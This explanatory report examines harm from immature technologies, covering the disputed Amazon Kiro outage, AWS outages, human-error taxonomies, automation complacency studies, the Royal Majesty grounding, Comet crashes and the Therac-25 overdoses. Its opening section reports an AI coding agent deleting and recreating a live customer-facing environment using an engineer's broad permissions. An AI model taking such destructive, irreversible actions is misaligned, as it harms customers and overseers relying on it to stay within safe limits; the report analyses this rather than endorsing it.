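# Misuse of technologies not yet mastered: user error, technical immaturity and their combination

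## What counts as misuse of a technology that is not yet mastered?

People often adopt a powerful technology before its makers understand how it fails or its users know how to handle it. Some of the resulting harm comes from users' mistakes, some from flaws in the unfinished technology, and some from both together. This happened with high-pressure steam in the nineteenth century and nuclear power in the twentieth, and it is happening again with artificial intelligence (AI). It is often hard to tell which kind of harm has occurred, and the people involved may disagree, as they did over a small outage at Amazon.

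The 13-hour outage took place in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. It became widely known in February 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers had allowed Amazon's own coding tool, Kiro, to change a system that customers use. Kiro is an AI agent, which means it can take actions such as running code or deleting files, as well as answer questions. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software setup it was working on.

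Amazon replied within a day, blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and "not AI". In cloud computing, a role is a named set of permissions that determines what a person or program may change, and someone had made this one's permissions too broad. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with an engineer making the change by hand.

Nobody disputes that there was an outage, that an AI tool was involved, or that the engineer had broader permissions than planned. The damage was small. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. GeekWire reported that the region was in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the outage. Even the senior AWS employee who criticised the company to the *Financial Times* called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

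The plural "outages" is disputed. The newspaper reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The two sides therefore disagree more about where it happened than about whether it happened. A more important gap is that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out.

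It also matters who allowed the agent to make the deletion. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the engineer's permissions. According to the same report, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Amazon answered that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. If so, a human decision contributed to the deletion, because someone either approved it or had changed the default setting.

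Outsiders cannot settle the matter because AWS never published its internal report on the cause, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact, and trouble with one cost-tracking tool in one region would hardly qualify. The competing accounts come from unnamed employees and from AWS, which sells Kiro to customers and so has an interest in the answer.

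Amazon said that it afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use) and added staff training. The Decoder remarked that these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of mere user error. That is only partly right, because a company can sensibly respond to a human slip with a new rule, so the safeguards don't show that the AI was at fault. They do suggest that before December one wrong setting could damage a live system without a second person checking it. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that allowing that much access without peer review was a mistake, whether or not AI was involved.

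### Three routes to harm

The dispute over Kiro is about which of three kinds of failure occurred. In user error, someone makes a mistake with a sound technology. In technical failure, the technology fails even though everyone uses it correctly. In a combined failure, the harm requires both a user's mistake and a flaw in the immature technology. AWS's history includes fairly clear cases of user error alone and of technical failure alone.

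The case of user error comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. On the morning of 28 February 2017 a team was investigating why the billing system of S3, the company's storage service, was running slowly. An authorised team member followed an established playbook, a set procedure for this kind of work, and ran a command to take a small number of servers out of service. The team member entered one of the inputs wrongly, and the command removed a larger set of servers than intended. A correct procedure existed and the person departed from it without meaning to. (Even here one can ask why the system let a single wrong input remove so much. A "sound" technology is a matter of degree.)

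The technical failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 the following afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it by looking up its name in the DNS, the internet's address book, and these lookups began to fail. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025), drawing on the company's analysis, attributes the failure to a latent defect in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's DNS entries, meaning a flaw that was already in the software but had not shown itself, and on this account the failure did not require anyone to make a mistake that night.

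It helps to tell the routes apart if we ask whether the harm would still have occurred without one of its ingredients. Without the wrong input in 2017, the command would have removed a few servers and nobody outside the team would have noticed. The October 2025 failure involved no user error to remove. If the *Financial Times* had its facts right, the Kiro outage was a combined failure, because removing either ingredient would have prevented it. The agent could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's permissions had been narrower, and even with wide permissions, the environment would have survived if the agent had made a modest repair or stopped to ask.

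Amazon's best argument against this reading is that any tool could have done the same damage with the same permissions. That is surely true, since an engineer with those permissions could have deleted everything by hand. But most people would hesitate to wipe a live system in order to fix it, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent went ahead. Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Figures on that would bear directly on the dispute, but without them, an assurance from the tool's seller can't carry much weight.

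The opposite simplification appears in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), classes the case as a malfunction of the AI system that directly caused the harm. It also describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, although the *Financial Times* reported that the engineers had allowed them. The entry's text was generated by an AI system, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as an official view, so it is weak evidence about the cause. It still shows how easily the same event can be recorded as pure user error in one place and pure malfunction in another.

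### What the terms mean

*Misuse* is using a technology in a way its makers did not intend or that it cannot safely handle, whether or not anyone means harm. Standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb is misuse. *Deliberate misuse* is misuse by someone who intends harm, such as a driver who aims a car at a pedestrian.

*User error* is an unintended departure by the user from correct use, as when a motorist fills a diesel car with petrol. The term only makes sense where somebody has established what correct use is. The maker of a diesel car knows which fuel the engine needs and prints it by the filler cap. A new technology may have no settled procedure for the user to depart from, and calling a failure "user error" then does little except assign blame. Kiro is an intermediate case. AWS normally required a second person to approve changes to live systems, but according to the newspaper,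 this requirement did not apply to engineers who worked through the AI tools. It is therefore debatable how far a correct way of using Kiro on live systems existed in December 2025.

*Technical immaturity* means that a technology's ways of failing, safe limits or correct procedures are not yet known or not yet built into it. For example, a new phone may overheat during ordinary charging because of a battery fault its maker has not found.

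Amazon's own staff reportedly described something close to this in March 2026, after a run of outages on the company's retail website, which is separate from AWS. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* cited a *Financial Times* report that one contributing factor was "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" ("GenAI" is generative AI, which produces text or code). According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the executive in charge, Dave Treadwell, proposed "controlled friction", meaning deliberate obstacles to changes in the most important parts of the site. According to news reports recounted by Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Amazon removed a reference to AI from the document before the staff meeting where it was due to be discussed.

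Amazon disputed the coverage here too. It said the outages were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Although Amazon offered this as a denial, it conceded that a person's mistake did its full damage only because of a weakness in the surrounding system, which it placed outside the AI.

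Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, was harsher and blamed reliance on a "powerful but immature technology" without proper safeguards. Its account needs some caution because it repeats a report, which Amazon calls false, that the company began to require extra senior reviews of AI-assisted changes. Although an outdated wiki page can mislead a human reader too, immaturity can lie in the permissions, documents and review rules that a company has not yet adapted to the AI model, as well as in the model itself.

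A *high-energy technology* holds or releases enough energy for one failure to kill or destroy at once. Examples range from the gas cylinder under a barbecue to boilers and reactors. Kiro is not a high-energy technology, and after its failure the service came back and AWS could investigate and change its rules. A bursting boiler can kill the people beside it before they can learn from the failure, so the same sort of mistake can matter much more with one technology than with another.

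Many writers on AI policy reserve "misuse" for intended harm, such as fraud or an attack planned with a chatbot's help, and classify honest mistakes as accidents. Safety engineers also count honest mistakes as misuse, particularly those a designer could have predicted, though their formal definitions differ. Giving an agent more access than it can safely handle, as in the Kiro outage, is ordinary misuse to a safety engineer but not to these policy writers. This report uses the broader sense but covers only unintended harm. Deliberate misuse raises different questions, because someone who wants to do damage will look for ways around safeguards that would stop a careless user.

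### The two sides of mastery

Both the makers and the users of a technology have to master it. The makers have to know how it fails and where its safe limits lie. The users need the skill and habits to work within those limits, and companies also need rules that people follow even on busy days. Makers and users can advance at very different speeds. In the S3 outage of 2017, a person made a mistake while carrying out an established procedure. In the DynamoDB outage, even the most skilful customer could not have repaired the defect, which was hidden in AWS's own address system.

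Neither Kiro's users nor its makers had got very far in mastering it. The tool had appeared only in 2025, and TechTarget reported that Amazon gave it new ways of working on 18 February 2026, one day before the *Financial Times* story. Frequent changes like this may improve a product but make some of what its users have learned out of date. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that the guardrails in AI tools are still "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". If he is right, makers have not yet built some of the safe limits into their tools, even where they know what those limits are.

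Users can know about a weakness and still not act on it. TechTarget cited a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool and so profits from worry about bad code. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to the shared project. That gap is wide, even allowing for SonarSource's interest in the result. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, attributed some of the trouble to collective learning about a new technology, but he expected people to keep using their existing peer reviews and test plans.

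The Kiro case suggests that such gaps open not only because makers and users are strangers to each other, and that better manuals would not always close them. The engineers who gave the agent its access worked for the company that built it, and could presumably have asked its developers how it behaved. In December, AWS lacked a requirement that a second person check any change to a live system beforehand. It could add that requirement without learning anything new about how Kiro chooses its actions.

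## How do users' mistakes turn into harm?

The team member who mistyped an input in the S3 outage of 2017 knew the right command and meant to enter it. Someone else might have chosen the wrong command and typed it correctly, or skipped a check to save time. People often call all of these "user error", but a remedy for one can be useless for another. A clearer screen helps someone who misreads it, but not someone who has decided to ignore it. The British psychologist James Reason therefore divided unsafe acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations.

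### Four kinds of unsafe act

Suppose a factory worker operates a stamping press, a machine that drives a heavy ram down onto sheet metal to shape it. She means to press the button that raises the ram but presses the identical button next to it. This is a slip, because she planned the right action but performed a different one. Later, a colleague calls her away while she is tightening the bolts that hold the die, the shaped block under the ram. When she returns, she forgets the last two bolts and starts the press, which is a lapse, or failure of memory.

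With a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. The operator hears grinding, concludes that the bearings need oil and oils them correctly, but the real problem is a crack in the die. Dain (2002), in *Normal Accidents*, makes the same distinction for medical equipment. In an error of execution, a person fails to complete a planned action as intended, while in an error of planning, the person uses the wrong plan. Finally, the operator may prop open the press's safety guard because it slows her down. Reason called this a violation, since she knowingly breaks the rule but intends no harm.

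Reason connected the errors, but not the violations, to three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had described. At the skill level, the operator feeds in sheets with practised movements that need little attention. At the rule level, she recognises a situation and applies a learned rule, such as "grinding means dry bearings". At the knowledge level, no rule fits, and she must work out what to do from whatever she understands about the machine.

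*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) summarises how the two schemes fit together. Slips happen at the skill level, when a person knows the task but their attention fails. Rule-based mistakes happen when a person misapplies a rule or has an inadequate one, as with the oiled bearings. Knowledge-based mistakes happen when a person lacks the knowledge to plan properly. For example, the operator may restart the press on a guess if it shows a fault code that she has never seen and the manual doesn't list.

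An onlooker often can't tell why a user made an error. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel classified errors by what an observer can see, and would list two bolts left loose as an omission. But the operator may have left them loose because a colleague interrupted her, because nobody had taught her that all the bolts matter, or because she was in a hurry and took the risk. A checklist might help in the first case, while the second calls for training and the third for a look at her workload.

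### What a new machine does to an experienced operator

Suppose the factory replaces the press with a computer-controlled model. The operator's practised movements no longer fit the controls, and her rules about noises refer to parts the new press doesn't have. She now has to think through jobs that she did automatically last week. Reason concluded that people make the most errors per opportunity at the knowledge level, although slips are more numerous in total because most of the working day is routine. Someone at the knowledge level has an incomplete picture of the machine, must keep several possibilities in mind at once, and tries out a plan for the first time on the real machine.

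Her old rules can also mislead her. If the new press makes a grinding sound for a different reason, she may well oil it anyway. Training could replace the old rule with a better one, but only after someone has found out what causes the sound. Bolton's classification assumes a correct procedure and an operator trained in it, and a new technology may have neither.

With practice, the operator eventually returns to the skill level and stops making many of her early mistakes. By then, however, she has also got used to a machine that nearly always works.

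### How checking fades

At first she measures every tenth part that comes off the new press. For weeks every part is good. Each check costs time and turns up nothing, so she measures one part in fifty, and then only when she remembers. The parts stay good, and so she has no sign that she is now checking too little. One day a sensor drifts out of adjustment and the press produces a batch of bad parts, which she ships. She has fallen into overreliance, which means trusting a system more than its actual reliability warrants. (Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied automation, used "misuse" for exactly this, a narrower sense than the one here.)

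Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. A person may overtrust a machine, or distrust one that works and lose its benefit. Trust should also follow changes from one moment to the next and differences between functions, which Lee and See call specificity. An operator whose press makes good parts 99% of the time may trust it the right amount in general but far too much on the day the sensor drifts.

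Lee and See also distinguish trust from the act of relying on something. A person short of time may rely on a machine they distrust, much like the developers in the SonarSource survey who doubted AI-written code but did not always check it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic test of fading vigilance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The software missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

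*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report published a year earlier, details an experiment with 24 adults that used this design. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. At high reliability the software caught 14 (87.5%), leaving two for the participant, and at low reliability it caught nine (56.25%), leaving seven. Participants had ten seconds to notice a missed malfunction and press the right key. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should focus on steering and fuel.

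The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven, people with variable software caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

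In a related study, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency, then had them supervise software whose reliability stayed constant. According to Lee and See, people who scored high for complacency caught 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low caught only 18.7%. This result was unexpected, and it suggests that choosing suspicious people to supervise software would not solve the problem of missed failures.

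In the 24-person experiment, people whose software always caught 87.5% of faults did no worse than those whose software always caught 56.25%. At least within that range, people stopped checking because the software's performance never changed, not because it was very good. The researchers thought this was because people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it and keep that opinion as long as nothing disturbs it.

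Workload played a part in the missed failures, since in the 1993 paper people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. But in the 24-person experiment, the more vigilant group steered and managed fuel just as well as the other group, as far as the researchers could measure. This weakens the defence that participants sensibly gave their attention to the tasks the researchers had stressed.

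The experiment also differs from real life in that even the better software missed a fault every five minutes on average, whereas a good navigation receiver may run for months without failing. The researchers suspected that complacency would also do damage at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they had not tested that. Their participants were not professionals, but Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later concluded in the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

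The way a machine presents its answer can lead people to rely on it too much or too little. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe studies in which students looked at about 200 pictures of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was there. When a computer aid gave its verdict first, the students erred more by following it when it was wrong (an error rate of 0.27) than by ignoring it when it was right (0.13). In other studies, the students answered before they saw the aid's verdict. At the end, they chose whether their earnings would depend on the accuracy of their own answers or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies measured different things, and Dzindolet and colleagues call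 it indirect evidence, but it suggests that people don't simply defer to computers.

### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal near the island of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, traces the loss of vigilance almost hour by hour.

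According to the NTSB, the cable to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver came apart about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for drift from wind and current. It gave a one-second series of chirps and from then on showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

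The autopilot's software did not detect the change of mode and kept steering by the estimated positions. A safeguard compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But both were now estimates that left out the drift, so they matched while wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest.

The ship carried a second, independent radio navigation system, Loran-C. The navigator had compared it with the GPS at about 12:30, shortly before the cable failed, and found that their positions were within about a mile of each other. After that, the officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS alone. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 the next day and again found a difference of about a mile. His testimony is hard to reconcile with an error that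 had reached at least 15 miles by 22:25.

At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where and when he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took the echo for the buoy, although glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. In Reason's terms this looks like a rule-based mistake, because a rule that normally works ("an echo in the right place at the right time is the buoy") failed when the ship was in the wrong place. After 20:00 the lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He explained this by saying he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

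The captain and all three officers were serving for the first time on a ship with an integrated bridge, which brings the navigation instruments and controls together, and the second officer had been with the company for less than six weeks. But inexperience does not fully explain what happened, because the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on this bridge. He said he used Loran-C only as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the small display that showed the failure was there throughout his watches. His familiarity with the bridge did not protect him, which is consistent with research on complacency.

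The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, objected that the board had stressed automation and all but ignored basic seamanship. The objection has some merit. RVS (2003), a research group at Bielefeld University, noted that the depth alarm was set to zero metres instead of the standard three. At three metres, according to Professional Mariner, it would have sounded as the ship crossed earlier shoals. If somebody forgot to reset it on leaving port, that lapse had nothing to do with understanding GPS. But the magazine overstates its case, because heeding lookouts is basic seamanship and the board's findings include the failure to do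 so. Automation also helps to explain why such basics were neglected, since an officer with a reliable position on his screen has less reason to think about a depth alarm.

### "User error" or "use error"?

After the accident the cruise line let the second officer go. That alone would have left the next officer with the same small display and unconnected alarm. In May 1995, a month before the grounding, William Hyman had warned makers of medical devices against looking no further than the person who made the mistake, in an article titled "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error". John Bethune, the editor who ran it, recalled twenty years later in 24×7, a magazine for hospital equipment technicians, that Hyman had urged manufacturers to stop blaming users and focus on usability.

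When a nurse sets an infusion pump to the wrong dose, people at first know only that something went wrong during use. Calling it "user error" blames the nurse before any investigation, and once people have someone to blame, they tend to stop looking for other causes. The term "use error" leaves open whether the nurse was careless or the pump had two confusingly similar keys. Hyman told 24×7 that hospital technicians should avoid disparaging users, even among themselves, and should ask why the error was made. He also advised them to be pessimists before a purchase and ask what mistakes each competing device could lead users to make.

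International standards for medical devices adopted the term "use error". Patterson and North (2006) reported that Peter Carstensen, an engineer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had told a 2005 conference that more than a third of device incidents involved use error and that more than half of recalls for design problems involved the user interface. The second figure suggests that interfaces were a common weak point, but neither shows how many use errors come from bad design. The FDA has since renewed its non-binding advice to manufacturers in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016).

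The old term is still in use. In 2015 a manager at a company that maintains hospital equipment told 24×7 that the company still reported "user error" as a statistic and had a contractual duty to reduce it. Changing the term achieves little if a company goes on counting errors and correcting people as before. Even with excellent controls, though, a trained operator will sometimes press the wrong button, so specialists who attribute every error to the design go too far. Designers can make such slips rarer and less harmful, but a slip alone doesn't show that the design is at fault.

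Violations are a harder problem for Hyman's view. The press operator who props open the guard has not misread anything, and the second officer knew that he had not seen the buoy. Describing either act as an error that merely happened during use seems evasive. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule has made a choice, and a workplace that treats every such choice as a design problem gives people little reason to keep its rules.

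Defenders of the term can reply that designers can often predict why people will break rules. Reason himself distinguished routine violations, which happen because a shortcut is easy and nobody objects, from violations that people commit because they can't otherwise get the job done. If the guard takes eight seconds to close and the quota allows six seconds per part, the factory can be fairly sure that somebody will prop the guard open. It could install a faster guard, lower the quota, or add an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the user does, so that the ram cannot move while the guard is open. With the interlock alone, however, operators would still be under pressure to hurry and may look for a way around it too.

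This reply works better for the guard than for the buoy. The second officer's false report had a foreseeable cause, since his screen had shown the ship on course all evening, but the screen didn't require him to claim a sighting. He can share the blame with the makers and the cruise line. A new machine gives people another reason to break rules. The operator of an old press has probably heard how someone lost a hand in it. Because nobody has yet been hurt on the new one, she may see the guard as only a delay.

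## What does technical immaturity add, and why do the two combine badly?

An immature technology lacks at least one of four things: knowledge of how it fails, known safe limits, interlocks, or a tested procedure for its users. The designers of a new press, for example, may know little more about its dangers than its operator does. Suppose the steel frame tends to crack. The designers first have to discover that frames fail in this way, and then find the safe limit, say 400,000 strokes. After that they can build in an interlock, such as a counter that stops the press at that number, and they can write an inspection routine and test it on tired people at the end of a shift.

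Makers tend to fill the gaps in that order, since nobody can design a safeguard against a failure they have never imagined. De Havilland, the British maker of the Comet airliner, overlooked a way its aircraft could fail. But a company can know about a danger and still leave out the safeguard. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built a radiation machine without interlocks that its previous model had.

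### The Comet

On 10 January 1954 a Comet left Rome for London with 35 people aboard. The same aircraft had opened the world's first scheduled jet passenger service in May 1952. About twenty minutes after take-off its radio cut out mid-sentence, and soon afterwards it fell into the sea off Elba, killing everyone aboard. *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), the report of the British court of inquiry, attributes the crash to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin.

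The crew did not cause it. The weather was good, and the court was satisfied that the captain could do his job and deal with emergencies. The flight engineer's licence had expired a month earlier, and he seems to have believed that it was still valid. That was a real departure from the rules, but renewing the licence would not have strengthened the cabin. (The role of the pilot is less clear in an earlier loss. In May 1953 another Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, and an Indian court left open whether gusts or the pilot's handling had overstressed it.)

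Metal that easily bears a load once may crack after bearing it thousands of times. The Comet cruised about twice as high as other airliners, in thinner air, so the pressure difference between the inside and outside of its cabin was about 50% greater than usual. Every flight loaded and unloaded the cabin skin.

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin thoroughly by the standards of the time. The rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and the company tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. Its engineers and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, as doubts about that belief grew, the company repeatedly applied the working pressure to a front section, and the metal cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 applications. No Comet had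 made more than about 800 pressurised flights by then, so the margin looked ample.

The result was misleading, at least partly because of the earlier tests. Doubling the pressure had permanently stretched the metal in the most heavily stressed places, which reduced the stress there when engineers later applied the normal pressure. This probably made the test section more durable than the cabins in service. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew this could happen but thought 18,000 cycles was more than enough to allow for it.

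After the Elba crash, the airline suspended its Comet flights. A committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and engineers made a long list of modifications. The regulator's chairman, Lord Brabazon, wrote that these covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". Flights resumed on 23 March, while salvage crews were still searching the seabed for wreckage. On 8 April a second Comet crashed near Naples, at about the same height and time after leaving Rome as the first.

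The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real flights made before the test. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Engineers knew that, under high stress, the lives of such structures can differ by a factor of nine or more, even when they are built to the same drawings. Measurements on the aircraft in the tank put the stress at the edge of the window at more than 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin and did not show the peak at the edge.

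The evidence about the Naples crash is thinner. The wreck lay about 3,300 feet down, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Britain's transport minister told the House of Commons that the court could give no positive answer about the cause (Hansard, 1955). The little that searchers recovered was consistent with fatigue.

The Comet's makers did not know how it failed, so they could not know its safe limit. They had guarded against the danger they knew about with a valve that opened if the cabin pressure rose slightly too high, but the valve could not stop a crack from growing at normal pressure. The court did not blame de Havilland for its ignorance "in the then state of knowledge". The decision to resume flights is harder to defend. The officials knew they had not found the cause, and a list of every failure they could imagine offered no protection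 against one they had considered and dismissed.

### A simple model of the risk

The passengers on the Comet were in danger even if the crew did everything right. With other machines the danger comes mostly from errors, and a small calculation shows how these two sources of risk combine. Let *u* be the chance that a user makes an error in any one use, *a* the chance of harm when the use is correct, and *b* the chance of harm after an error. The risk per use is then

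(1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*.

The first part is the risk from correct use, and the second is the risk from errors. The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | *u* | *a* | *b* | Risk per use | Multiple of the mature case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature machine, practised users | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Mature machine, unpractised users | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
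| Immature machine, practised users | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ | 55 |
| Immature machine, unpractised users | 0.05 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 5.10 × 10⁻⁴ | 256 |

In a million uses, the mature machine would cause about two accidents with practised users, and the immature machine would cause about 510 with unpractised users. The last row shows this as a factor of 256, compared with about 165 (3 times 55) if the two problems simply multiplied each other. The factor is higher because errors account for about nine tenths of the risk on the immature machine but only half on the mature one. Making errors five times as common therefore multiplies the total risk by 4.6 on the immature machine and by roughly 3 on the mature one.

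This depends on the assumption that immaturity makes correct use ten times as dangerous but errors a hundred times as dangerous. If both had risen tenfold, the two effects would simply have multiplied. There is some reason to expect *b* to rise faster than *a*, because new machines often lack interlocks and recovery procedures, which matter most after something has gone wrong. But this isn't always the case, and with the Comet the problem was *a*, the danger of correct use.

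The model also allows a rough comparison of remedies. Starting from the worst row, training that returns *u* to 0.01 cuts the risk by a factor of 4.6. An interlock that returns *b* to 10⁻⁴ cuts it by a factor of 35, even if users make just as many errors. Nobody knows these numbers in advance for real machines, but two radiation machines that shared a software flaw come close to a natural experiment on *b*, because only one had the interlocks.

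### The Therac-25

The machine without them was the Therac-25, which AECL sold for treating cancer. It gave six patients massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, by the computer scientists Leveson and Turner (1993). Leveson later pointed out in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents. Their account therefore relies on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and parts of the story are missing.

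The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the skin. For X-ray treatment, a beam about a hundred times as strong hit a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out and absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could hit the patient directly and burn them.

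Engineers understood this hazard, and the previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against it. In the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied on software for much of the protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting code from older machines. When AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983, it left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

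By using the machine, operators learned habits that later proved dangerous. Before AECL installed the first unit, operators had complained that typing in a treatment took too long, so the company let them copy values by pressing the return key. When something went wrong, the screen might show only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. For many of these malfunctions, the operator could press "P", for "proceed", and carry on. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days there were about 40 malfunctions of a single type. Operators had got used to harmless failures, and one testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

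On 21 March 1986 this operator was treating a man's back at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. She typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the machine had verified the settings, so she turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P", as she normally did.

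In the shielded treatment room, the patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations after the accident estimated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

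AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same slip while preparing to treat a man's face. "Malfunction 54" appeared again, and the man died three weeks later.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the overdose occurred only if the entries were edited quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could edit them fast enough. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault either until Hager told him that the edits had to be fast.

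The cause was how the software handled corrections. After an operator entered a treatment, the program took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets. It was supposed to check for edits throughout that time, but after the first delay it cleared the marker that turned the checking on. If the operator then changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the part of the program that set the beam did not detect the change. Another part, which positioned the turntable, did use the new entry. The turntable could therefore be ready for electrons while the beam was still set for X-rays, and nothing in the software compared the two. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the instruments measuring the dose, so the screen showed far too little radiation.

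A beginner who corrected an entry slowly would have been safe. Practice had made the operator faster, and her speed exposed the flaw.

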